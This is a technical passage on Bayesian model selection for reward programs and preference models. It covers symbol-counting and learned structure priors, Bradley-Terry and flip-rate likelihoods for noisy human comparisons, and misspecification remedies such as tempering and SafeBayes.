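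A common prior on program structure is based on counting the possible arrangements of symbols. If a program has k symbols, n of them distinct, there are nᵏ ways to fill its k positions, so specifying one takes ln(nᵏ) = k ln n nats. (Here k and n count symbols, whereas in BIC they count parameters and observations.) Kronberger and colleagues leave the fitted parameters out of k because other terms already penalize them.

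| Program | Symbols, without weights | k | n | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ×, correctness | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B | +, ×, correctness, ×, length | 5 | 4 | 6.9 |

The structure penalty is 5.55 nats larger for B than for A, which turns B's 2.85-nat lead under BIC into a 2.7-nat deficit. A also leads by 1.8 nats under the fractional Bayes factor with the same penalty. B's lead before the penalty never exceeds 3.8 nats under any zero-centred bell-curve prior, so no choice of prior width would put B ahead. More data would, if B's improvement in fit is real, because that improvement keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed. If half a nat of B's advantage is noise and the rest is real, B would overtake A at about 320 comparisons.

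Some details of the count are arbitrary. Bartlett and colleagues also count parameters as symbols, which would widen the gap between A and B from 5.5 to 8 nats if all weights counted as one kind of symbol. The formula also assumes that whoever decodes the program already knows which n symbols it uses. If a search could choose from 100 features, naming each feature the program uses would add 4.6 nats.

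Despite this arbitrariness, the structure term worked well in tests by Kronberger and colleagues. They ran genetic programming 100 times on each of 34 regression problems and used several criteria to pick a formula from the same candidates. The description length, which includes the structure term, had a 73% chance of beating plain BIC on test error, but only a 52% chance against either BIC or the fractional Bayes factor when these included the same term. Adding the structure term therefore mattered more than the choice of parameter penalty.

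The benefit was largest on some of the small data sets. On one problem with 50 observations, the median R² on test data was −1.63 with plain BIC and 0.82 with the structure term. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. But AIC did best on a chemical data set with over 3,000 observations. All of these problems have numerical targets, and the search inserted symbols at random. A language model that edits reward programs makes more sensible changes, so it may need a smaller penalty.

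### From formulas to reward code

A penalty per symbol depends on the language of the program. Desmond gives the example of tan(x), which is shorter in a language that has a tangent function than in one that must write it as sin(x)/cos(x). The penalties for the two versions are 1.4 and 6.9 nats, the same as for A and B. The function's prior probability is thus 256 times higher in the first language than in the second. This factor is larger than the 245 by which the comparisons favour B over A at the best-fitting weights.

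In theory, the lengths of a program in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them. This bound is of little use with 200 comparisons. A program that guesses at random needs 138.6 nats to encode the raters' choices, so no other program can save more than 138.6 nats, and a translator would be far longer than that. A program of 50 symbols drawn from a set of 16 also takes 138.6 nats to encode, which would cancel the gain from predicting every choice correctly. Reward programs as long as those Eureka writes could easily exceed this length, and a penalty per symbol would then reject them however accurate they were.

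Library calls have the opposite effect and can give complicated programs a small penalty. A reward program can call a function that asks a large neural network whether an answer is helpful. If the program multiplies the result by one weight, its penalty is 1.4 nats, the same as program A's, even though the network may have billions of parameters. This is reasonable if the network existed before the raters made their judgements, since it can't have fitted their noise. But if the search wrote the function using those judgements, the penalty should include the function's own code. Otherwise, a search could move all of C into a helper function and be penalised only for a single call.

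### Learning a structure prior from examples

The formula k ln n ignores the order of the symbols. Desmond compares sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) with sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), which contain the same symbols and so have the same k ln n, although a physicist would expect the first far more often. Bartlett and colleagues therefore learned a structure prior from 161 equations in physics textbooks and on Wikipedia. Their prior is an n-gram model, which gives each symbol a probability based on the symbols just before it, here the operator directly above it in the formula's tree. For combinations that never occur in the training equations, the model uses the frequency of the symbol alone, so unfamiliar formulas remain possible.

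Bartlett and colleagues tested the n-gram prior on measurements of 1,590 supernovae, which show how fast the universe has expanded. With the per-symbol penalty, the best formula contained xˣ, which is short but rare in physics. When they used the n-gram prior instead, formulas with xˣ dropped out of the top four, and the standard cosmological equation, which was not among the 161 examples, rose to fourth.

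The per-symbol penalty recovered the true formula more reliably than the n-gram prior on three of five artificial benchmarks, including a plain square root. The n-gram prior did better on a curve that rises and levels off, a shape with many scientific uses. It also picked up accidental patterns in its training set, such as a 0.41-nat preference for dividing by a parameter over multiplying by it. An n-gram model trained on existing reward code would similarly learn the habits of the people who wrote it, including their mistakes.

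People's own goals could supply a different set of examples. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom and translated 98 of the games into programs. Each is a reward program that takes a record of a player's actions and returns a score. The team found 126 structures in the programs, such as an object moving while nobody holds it. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, and the 63 that appeared only once made up about 12%. By a standard estimate, which Bartlett and colleagues also use in their n-gram model, a prior should reserve about the same share of its probability for structures that don't appear in the games.

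Davidson and colleagues suggest that such programs could serve as a prior for inferring a person's goal from behaviour, but their best model of human games is a fitness score trained to tell the 98 games from about 100,000 corrupted copies. The score ranks programs without giving them probabilities, so it can't go directly into Bayes' rule. A grammar with rule frequencies fitted to the games does give probabilities, but programs sampled from it had low fitness scores. A prior for reward models would also need data on how people judge answers, rather than on the bedroom games they invent. Even these data would record the goals people state, which may differ from the motives behind their ratings.

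### Language models as priors

A large language model can serve as a structure prior for ordinary code or written instructions, because it assigns a probability to any text. If it predicts each of a program's 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7, the program's negative log prior is 107 nats. Comments and variable names increase this number although they don't affect the scores, so two programs that behave identically can have very different priors.

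Using a language model to write the candidates does not by itself apply this prior. Bartlett and colleagues note that methods that use neural networks to propose formulas usually choose among them by fit alone. A search that ranks a language model's reward programs only by their evidence likewise gives every proposed program the same prior probability, however unlikely the model was to write it.

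Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, build such a prior into the training of a model that writes rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. For each question the model writes a rubric, and a small fixed judge uses it to score two answers. The method treats the rubric as a latent variable, an unobserved cause of the preference between the answers. The prior on a rubric is the probability that the original language model, before this training, would have written it. The evidence would average the probability of the preference over every possible rubric, which is impossible to compute. Li and colleagues instead derive a lower bound on its logarithm:

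average log-likelihood of the preference − KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence is the average number of nats by which a rubric from the trained model is more probable under that model than under the original one. It therefore penalizes the trained model for writing rubrics that were unlikely under the original model. This penalty applies to every question because each question gets its own rubric, whereas a reward program would be penalized once for its structure and could then score all the answers.

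The actual training departs from this bound. Li and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with the difference between the two answers' scores plus a bonus for correct formatting. They multiply the KL term by 0.001, where the bound requires 1, though the two settings are not directly comparable because the new reward is not in nats. The preferences also come from the system itself, for instance by assuming that a later version's answer is better than an earlier one's. EvoLM therefore shows how to write down a prior over rubrics, but it doesn't test whether the prior prevents overfitting to human raters.

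Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, control the size of a set of rubrics without a prior. In their method, known as Auto-Rubric, a language model writes a criterion to explain each preference and revises it until a judge using it picks the preferred answer. A criterion that explains a rater's mistake can pass this check too. The method then converts the criteria into vectors that represent their meaning and selects a varied subset by maximising the coding rate

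½ ln det(I + EᵀE/(ε²m))

where the columns of E are the vectors for the m selected criteria and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. If the vectors have length one, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Adding a copy to the unrelated pair lowers it by 0.03. The selection stops once new criteria add almost nothing.

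Like the Laplace approximation, the coding rate contains half the log of a determinant. A larger determinant lowers the evidence in the Laplace approximation, where it measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, but is better in the coding rate, where it measures how much the criteria differ in meaning. The coding rate doesn't use the raters' preferences, so it removes duplicates but can't detect a distinctive criterion that fits only noise.

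Selection by coding rate still gave higher accuracy than random selection on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models (82.3% against 79.1%). The final set of about 60 criteria came from only 70 comparisons, which contain at most 48.5 nats of information. A structure prior with a penalty of even one nat per criterion would therefore have ruled out the full set. Yet the criteria raised the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-8B, from 74.4% to 80.9% on the same benchmark. Much of their content probably came from the language model's existing knowledge, which 70 comparisons could not supply or confirm.

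The evidence could not have guided this selection anyway, because the judge picks the better answer without giving a probability. Xie and colleagues therefore replaced the log-likelihood with a count of correct choices.

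## A likelihood for human judgements

Like Auto-Rubric's judge, a candidate scored by a rank correlation or a success rate has no likelihood. Kronberger and colleagues note that criteria such as BIC and the fractional Bayes factor "cannot be applied directly to non-likelihood losses". A developer can still compare such candidates on a held-out set, but to use the model evidence, they must decide how a candidate's scores translate into probabilities of raters' judgements, which amounts to a theory of raters' mistakes.

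### From reward gaps to probabilities

The usual choice for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let g be the reward gap, the score a program gives to answer a minus the score it gives to answer b. The probability that a rater prefers a is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g))

The function σ is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.75%. The three invented reward programs use this formula.

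*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) derives such curves by assuming that a rater perceives the value of each answer with some random error and picks the one that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the result is the logistic. If they follow a normal distribution, it is the probit model, Φ(g/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s sets the size of the errors.

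With a suitable s, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. They can still give quite different model evidence, because the logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. If a rater picks the lower-scored response despite a gap of 6, the logistic gives that choice a probability of 0.25% and the probit gives it 0.02%, which reduces the log likelihood by 6.0 and 8.5 nats respectively.

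The formula depends only on differences between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. So if a search adds the same bonus to every answer's score, BIC penalises the bonus but the exact evidence does not.

The raters' inconsistency sets the scale of the scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides the gap between two scores by a temperature T to make simulated raters noisier. A rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 does so only 75% of the time at T = 2. Doubling both T and every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so developers usually fix T at 1. A prior on a weight is then also an assumption about how consistent the raters are, and a width that suits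 careful experts may be too wide for hurried crowd workers.

### What the comparison models assume

Both models assume that every choice reflects a single utility, or scale of value. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so if raters prefer a to b 75% of the time and b to c 75% of the time, they must prefer a to c 90% of the time. Real preferences can be circular, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to raters deciding different comparisons on different features. AI judges may not follow a single utility either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker condition, which in the 75% example requires only that a be preferred to c at least 75% of the time. All the language models it tested violated this condition more than any single ranking with independent noise could explain.

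The models also treat judgements as independent once the scores are known. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures. Each temperature had its own random error, such as a draught might cause, which recurred in every comparison involving that temperature. A probit model that assumed independent errors fitted this noise as if it were preference, and its estimates were overconfident. The same could happen when one answer appears in several pairs or one tired rater judges a whole batch.

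The last assumption is that errors become rarer as the gap grows. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some support. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

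### Labels for monitors

A monitor gives each item a probability p of being harmful. Under the Bernoulli model, the likelihood of a label is p if the labeller marked the item harmful and 1 − p if not. Training the Gemini probes maximises this likelihood. The model assumes that all labellers apply the same standard and that labels are independent. Independence is doubtful if many of the attack prompts are near-copies of one another.

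Labelling errors can be more common in one direction than the other. *CleanRM* (2026) gives binary labels two error rates. If labellers miss a fraction m of harmful items and wrongly flag a fraction f of harmless ones, the probability of a "harmful" label is

f + (1 − f − m) p

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that unequal error rates for the two positions in a pair reduce to equal ones, so a likelihood for comparisons can use a single error rate.

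For monitors, the distinction matters most when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and labellers catch all 10 but wrongly flag 1% of the rest. About half of the harmful labels are then wrong, even though 99% of all labels are right. High agreement between labellers is equally uninformative when one label is rare. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use stored preferences, reports a question on which two annotators agreed in 97.75% of cases. Chance would have produced 97.77% agreement, because each annotator gave nearly every case the same label.

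*CleanRM* also lets the error rates vary from item to item, since some items are harder to judge. But if the rates could vary freely, any label could be attributed to error. A developer would have to tie the rates to features of the items or put a prior on them, and the evidence would then penalise this flexibility too.

### Mislabelled pairs and the price of complexity

A rater who clicks the wrong button can do so on an easy pair as well as a hard one. Bradley-Terry has no place for such slips, because it predicts almost no errors at large gaps. The simplest remedy is to assume that each recorded choice is reversed with probability e, the flip rate. The record shows a either because the rater preferred a and no flip occurred, or because the rater preferred b and one did:

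(1 − e) σ(g) + e σ(−g) = e + (1 − 2e) σ(g)

The probability now lies between e and 1 − e instead of between 0 and 1. The same formula covers raters who sometimes guess, since guessing on a fifth of pairs has the same effect as a flip rate of 0.1.

Suppose raters mislabel three of the 200 pairs, and in each a program scores the rejected answer 6 higher than the preferred one. Program B would produce this gap between two equally correct answers if their lengths differed by about 900 words. A search could add conditional terms that predict these three labels and leave the other predictions unchanged. BIC's penalty is 2.65 nats for each new parameter.

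| Noise model | Cost of one mislabelled pair (nats) | Cost of three (nats) | Extra parameters that fitting all three would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, no flips | 8.5 | 25.4 | 9 |
| Logistic, no flips | 6.0 | 18.0 | 6 |
| Logistic, e = 0.02 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 4 |
| Logistic, e = 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 2 |

Three slips can thus justify two to nine extra parameters, depending on the noise model. A term that needs four parameters to explain them would be accepted under a plain Bradley-Terry model and rejected with e = 0.1, although the program, the data and the penalty per parameter are the same. The flip rate also reduces the effect of mislabelled pairs on the existing weights. At a gap of 6 and e = 0.1, the gradient from a mislabelled pair is about 50 times smaller than it is without flips.

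A high flip rate also lowers the probability of correct labels. With e = 0.1, the model gives even the easiest choice a probability of no more than 90%, so it loses about 0.1 nats on each correct label. If the other 197 pairs also had gaps of 6 and correct labels, it would lose 20.7 nats on them, more than the 11.2 nats saved on the three mistakes. The data can therefore help to set e if they include pairs with large gaps. At small gaps, a flip rate of 0.1 has almost the same effect as shrinking every weight by 20%. The invented programs give choices a typical probability of about 0.6, so their 200 comparisons would provide little information about e, and its prior would matter.

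That prior should rule out values of e above one half. Reversing the sign of every score and replacing e with 1 − e leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data alone can't distinguish a good reward program with careful raters from an inverted program with raters who are usually wrong. These two solutions would train policies towards opposite goals. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of the flip model with a separate rate for each annotator, and warns that a related model has the same symmetry.

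Some popular corrections for noisy labels work in training but provide no likelihood. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons and subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the loss. With a flip rate of 0.1, a correctly labelled pair with a gap of 6 gets a loss of −0.75, which as a negative log-likelihood would mean a probability of 2.1. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) weights each pair as clean, flipped or tied, but states that these weights are not calibrated probabilities from a full model of the data.

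*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a margin loss, which replaces σ(g) with σ(g − m) to require a gap larger than m. The probabilities of the two choices then sum to less than one. For a fixed m, a developer can fix this by letting raters declare ties and assigning the missing probability to that option. With m = 1, two equally good answers would tie 46% of the time.

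### Measured disagreement and label error

In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the same side was chosen both times in 68.0% of all 75 comparisons. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently each time, would be expected to agree with themselves this often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true consistency may be a little higher, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a disagreement.

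The remaining 20% includes reversals that Bradley-Terry already predicts when the gap is small, so it is not an estimate of e. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons from that model with no flips, and 33.6% of the labels still differed from the noiseless ones. The flip rate, e, is the error that remains when one answer is far better. For the "much better" pairs, the retest calculation gives about 15%, which is a rough upper limit on e in the retest study. The limit does not hold if raters repeat a mistake in both sessions, for example by misreading an answer the same way twice.

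Agreement between different people is lower still in some tasks. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, only two agreed on 52.54%, and none agreed on 8.29%. Two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that qualified evaluators comparing complex answers were highly inconsistent when the order of the two answers was swapped. Different people judged the two orders, so this inconsistency combines the effect of order with real differences of opinion.

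Raters are unlikely to correct their own mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses. On four trials each, it presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked, and 39 people noticed none of the swaps. Asking raters to confirm or explain their choices would therefore catch few errors.

Software estimates of label error vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five public data sets. It flagged 1.44% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. Nobody relabelled the flagged items by hand. If 48% of SHP's labels were really flipped, they would carry almost no information, so the flagged labels probably also include close calls and honest disagreements.

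*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that flip rates of 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. The retest result is compatible with this range but can't confirm it. Pan and colleagues argue against using any single rate, because annotators make more errors on difficult prompts. When comparing reward programs, a reasonable compromise is to use the same prior on e for every candidate, concentrated below 0.2, and then check whether the ranking changes at either end of the range.

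### What pooled judgements estimate

Most reward models treat the judgements of many raters as if one person had made them. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer P to answer Q, with a reward gap of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer Q, with a reward gap of 3. P wins 62% of the comparisons in the larger group and 5% in the smaller one. Overall, it wins 45%, so the pooled reward model ranks Q higher, although most raters prefer P. If the larger group supplied 80% of the comparisons, P would win 51% and the ranking would reverse.

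The pooled reward therefore depends on who rates and how consistently each group chooses. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that pooling estimates the result of an aggregation rule, like the voting rule in an election, rather than a neutral human preference. That rule can resemble the Borda count, which ranks each option by how well it does on average against all the others.

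The rule can also produce a reward that ranks one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. Rawat sets out a proof of this by Ge and colleagues (2024) for rewards that are a weighted sum of an answer's features and are fitted to pooled comparisons. It can happen when the two answers are nearly identical, because comparisons of other answers then determine the weights.

The choice of pairs also affects the fitted reward model. Even if each group of raters follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the mixture of groups usually doesn't. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the mixture finds the closest one, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A developer who collects more comparisons of long answers gets a reward model that fits preferences about long answers better and may fit others worse. How much this mismatch distorts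 the evidence is a separate problem.

Pooling also hides how much raters disagree. A 50–50 split could come from raters who are all indifferent or from two equal camps with strong opposite views. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise choices alone can't identify the mixture of preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that raters sometimes disagree because several answers are acceptable, not because of error. A flip rate would wrongly treat this disagreement as noise.

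Replacing several votes with the majority's choice loses still more information, since a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split become the same label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses the share of votes for each answer, and lists four public data sets with several annotations per pair, including HelpSteer3 and MultiPref. A likelihood can include each vote separately, but votes on the same pair carry less information than votes on different pairs, because anything misleading about the pair affects all of its votes.

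### Policy success and ratings of behaviour

It is easy to write a probability model for scores based on policy success, such as those in Eureka and R2E. If a policy has the same chance of success in every trial, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. With uniform priors on those chances, a program whose policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials has a 68% probability of being truly better than one whose policy succeeds in 7 of 10.

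This calculation reduces the risk of being misled by lucky runs but does not penalise complexity, because its unknown is the policy's success rate rather than the program's weights. It also gives no Bayes factor between the programs, because that would require both to predict the same data, and each program produces its own. To use model evidence, a developer would need a model that predicts a policy's success from the reward program before training. Without one, the developer has to compare the programs using repeated trials and tests on new tasks.

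Ratings of behaviour are easier to convert into a likelihood. The Elo system that REvolve applies to choices between video clips is a form of Bradley-Terry model, in which a lead of 174 points corresponds to a gap of 1. But Elo gives each policy a separate strength and does not use the reward program's code. A developer could instead have every reward program score both clips in each pair and use the difference in total reward as the gap. These totals might be in the hundreds, so the model would also need a fitted temperature.

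All the programs would then predict the same 200 judgements, including those of clips from policies trained on other programs, so their evidence would be comparable. However, this would test whether a program recognises behaviour that people like, and training a policy on that program might still not produce such behaviour.

People may also judge behaviour by a different standard from the task's reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human comparisons of a simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases on one data set and 55% on another. The paper calls this label noise, but random mistakes can raise the expected rate only to 50%. Unless the excess is due to chance, the raters were probably responding to something the reward leaves out. A flip rate would be the wrong correction because it assumes that raters try to apply the reward's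 standard and sometimes fail.

Numerical ratings need a model of how each rater uses the scale. Chittepu and colleagues note that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. A simple likelihood models each rating as the program's score times the rater's slope, plus the rater's offset and a normally distributed error. For ten raters this adds 20 parameters, which would add a BIC penalty of about 53 nats with 200 ratings, but the penalty is the same for every candidate, so the ranking does not change. Alternatively, a developer can turn the ratings into comparisons between items that the same rater scored. This removes the offsets but discards the size of the differences.

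## When the likelihood is wrong

A candidate is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes how the raters produced their judgements. Bradley-Terry assumes that raters share a single utility, that their judgements are independent, and that errors are rare when the gap in utility is large. Human raters can violate all three assumptions at once. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers a wrong likelihood somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of a wrong likelihood.

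### The closest candidate

Even when every candidate is wrong, the evidence usually has a definite target. In large samples it favours the candidate closest to the true process in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate that gives a judgement y the probability p(y | w), the divergence is

KL = Σ g(y) ln [g(y) / p(y | w)]

where g(y) is the true probability of the judgement and the sum covers every judgement the rater could make. The divergence is zero if the candidate's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. If raters prefer the longer answer 75% of the time and a candidate puts the rate at 60%, the divergence is 0.05 nats per comparison. Over 200 comparisons, that candidate would score about 10 nats below one with the right rate.

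Within one candidate, the posterior normally concentrates around the parameter values with the smallest divergence from the true distribution of judgements. Between candidates, the one with the smaller minimum divergence has an advantage in log likelihood that grows in proportion to the number of judgements, so the advantage eventually outweighs any larger Occam penalty.

The closest candidate in this sense does not always rank answers best. Suppose a program with fixed constants picks the rater's favourite in 85% of pairs, always with a reward gap of 6. Its average log-likelihood is −0.90 nats per pair, which is worse than guessing (−0.69), because each wrong pick lowers the total by about 6 nats. A program that is right in only 65% of pairs and assigns its choices a probability of 65% scores −0.65. Over 200 comparisons, the evidence would favour the less accurate program by about 51 nats.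 The developer could correct this particular error by including a fitted temperature.

When two models are equally far from the truth, a large sample will usually still give one of them a high probability, and chance determines which one. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show this with a fair coin and two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. After 1,000 tosses, one of the models has a probability above 99% in about 73% of data sets, and after a million tosses in about 99%. The same would happen with two reward programs if raters were indifferent to length, but one program assumed that they choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the other assumed 40%. With 200 comparisons, one of the programs would have a probability above 99% about 44% of the time.

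The problem can persist even when one model is slightly more accurate. When Yang and Zhu changed the first model to 42%, making it closer to the truth than the second, the worse model still received more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of data sets with 1,000 tosses. They found no such reversals when both models erred in the same direction.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) derives how much the log Bayes factor for linear regressions varies between data sets. It varies most when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, have many parameters that they don't share, or assume less noise than the data contain. A and B share their correctness weight, which limits the variation. Evolved programs with unrelated structures would not have this limit.

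### Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment

Misspecification can also make the complexity penalty fail. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this on a regression problem that looks easy. They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to zero-mean noise. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The true regression function, the average of y at each x, is therefore zero everywhere, and about half the points lie exactly on it.

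The candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and each assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. That assumption is false because the points at the origin have no noise. The set still contains a very good answer, a flat line at zero with the average noise level. It is the closest in KL divergence, has the lowest squared error and correctly predicts the size of its own errors. The prior also gives substantial probability to the simplest model.

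After 100 points, the posterior average was nevertheless a wavy curve far from zero at most values of x. The same method performed very well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at the origin, so the harm came from points that agreed perfectly with the right answer.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments replaced the polynomials with up to 50 or 100 independent input variables, of which only four affected y. When the noise really was constant, Bayesian model selection worked very well, and adding irrelevant variables made no difference. When half the points were noiseless zeros, the posterior shifted to larger and larger models as data arrived. Averaged over the first 100 points, the squared error was about three times that of the best model. Performance eventually recovered, but later with 100 variables than with 50. This suggests that it might never recover with an unlimited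 number of variables, though Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this.

No single model in the set can have less noise at the origin than elsewhere, but an average over the posterior can. In a large model the fitted noise is small, and uncertainty about the many coefficients widens the average prediction much more away from the origin than at it. The average therefore gives the noiseless points at the origin a very high probability. This gain outweighs its loss on the noisy points, so its total log-loss (the negative log of the probability it gave to the data) is lower than that of the best single distribution in the set. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

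The evidence adds up the log-loss of these averaged predictions, so it is higher for the large models. Squared error depends only on the centre of each prediction, and that centre is wrong almost everywhere except at the origin. If the model and prior were correct, the averaged predictions would have at most an e⁻ᴷ chance of beating a parameter setting drawn from the prior by K nats or more. In one run, the lead was more than 30 nats after about 90 data points, which would have a probability below e⁻³⁰.

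AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems on these data, so replacing the evidence with another standard criterion did not solve the problem. But the example is deliberately extreme. The same effects occurred but were smaller when the easy points also had a little noise, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause them.

### Easy and hard pairs

Comparisons also mix easy and hard cases. Suppose that each of 200 pairs contains one correct answer and one with an error. Raters choose the correct answer 98% of the time in the half where the error is obvious, and 60% of the time in the half where it is subtle. Program A's only input is which answer is correct, so it gives that answer a 79% probability of being chosen in every pair.

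A search could add terms that widen the score gap between two answers when an error is obvious and narrow it when an error is subtle. These terms would raise the log-likelihood by about 26 nats, enough to offset BIC's penalty for nine extra weights, but they would not change which answer ranks higher in any pair. They would describe how reliably raters notice errors, and a policy trained on the program would be rewarded as if that were part of the goal. Giving every candidate separate temperatures for obvious and subtle errors would remove most of the incentive to add these terms.

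As in the regression experiment, added complexity gains evidence from differences in noise. The effect may be weaker for comparisons, because a program can gain at most 0.69 nats over guessing on any pair, while a probability density can rise without limit as the predicted noise shrinks. But Bradley-Terry is a form of logistic regression, and *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) reports an artificial example in which ordinary Bayesian logistic regression also fails. Neither team used human comparisons, so the danger to reward models is an inference from regression.

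### Tempering and SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen's proposed repair is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below one, before combining it with the prior:

posterior ∝ p(w | M) × p(D | w, M)^η

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power. A power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. A power of one half makes 200 judgements count as 100. The fractional Bayes factor also uses a power of the likelihood, but to construct a prior rather than to discount the data.

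De Heide and colleagues fitted flexible wave-shaped curves to 50 points, about half of which were noiseless zeros, under a prior that favours small coefficients. The ordinary posterior still fitted the noise, while raising the likelihood to the power 0.25 gave excellent results. They also prove, under technical conditions, that for logistic regression and related models some positive power makes the posterior concentrate around the closest parameter values, but the proof does not show how to choose that power.

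We can't use the evidence to choose the power, because hypercompression biases it toward values near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm instead scores each of a range of powers, such as 1, 0.79 and 0.63, by going through the data in order. Before each judgement, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then calculates each parameter setting's log-loss on the next judgement and averages these losses over the posterior. It chooses the power with the smallest total.

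The ordinary evidence uses the logarithm of the average probability, while SafeBayes uses the average of the logarithms. Suppose the posterior is split equally between two settings, which give the rater's next choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The average probability is 0.6, so the loss under the ordinary evidence is 0.51 nats. Under SafeBayes, the loss is 0.65 nats, the average of 0.11 and 1.20. The difference grows when settings with high posterior probability disagree, so SafeBayes does not reward predictions that only a mixture of settings can make. If the difference keeps accumulating quickly, that is a sign of misspecification.

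In the main experiment with misspecified noise, SafeBayes usually chose a power near 0.4. It found the right number of variables quickly and predicted far better than the ordinary posterior. When the noise assumption was correct, it was slightly worse at choosing among models but still competitive. SafeBayes requires considerable computation. With the 25 powers that Grünwald and van Ommen tried, 200 comparisons would require computing 5,000 posteriors for each reward program.

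Even when the model is misspecified, they recommend the ordinary posterior to anyone who cares only about log-loss. Reward model developers usually care more about which answer ranks higher, so the case for tempering is stronger for them.

### Choosing the power

Wu and Martin (2020) compared SafeBayes with three other ways to choose the power in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. Holmes and Walker choose it so that the data are expected to provide as much information as they would under a correct model. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of a bootstrap, which refits the model to reweighted data. Syring and Martin adjust the power until 95% intervals from resampled data contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

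The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in the most severe cases. In the linear regression, the noise varied with one of the inputs. In the logistic regression, the curve linking the input to the probability had the wrong shape.

| Method | Linear, 100 points | Linear, 400 points | Logistic, 100 points | Logistic, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
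| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

All four methods failed in the severe logistic case, and they did worse with more data. The closest parameter values gave the wrong answer for how large a medical improvement must be before patients notice it. Raising the likelihood to a power changes the width of the posterior but hardly moves its centre, so with more data the intervals shrank around the wrong value.

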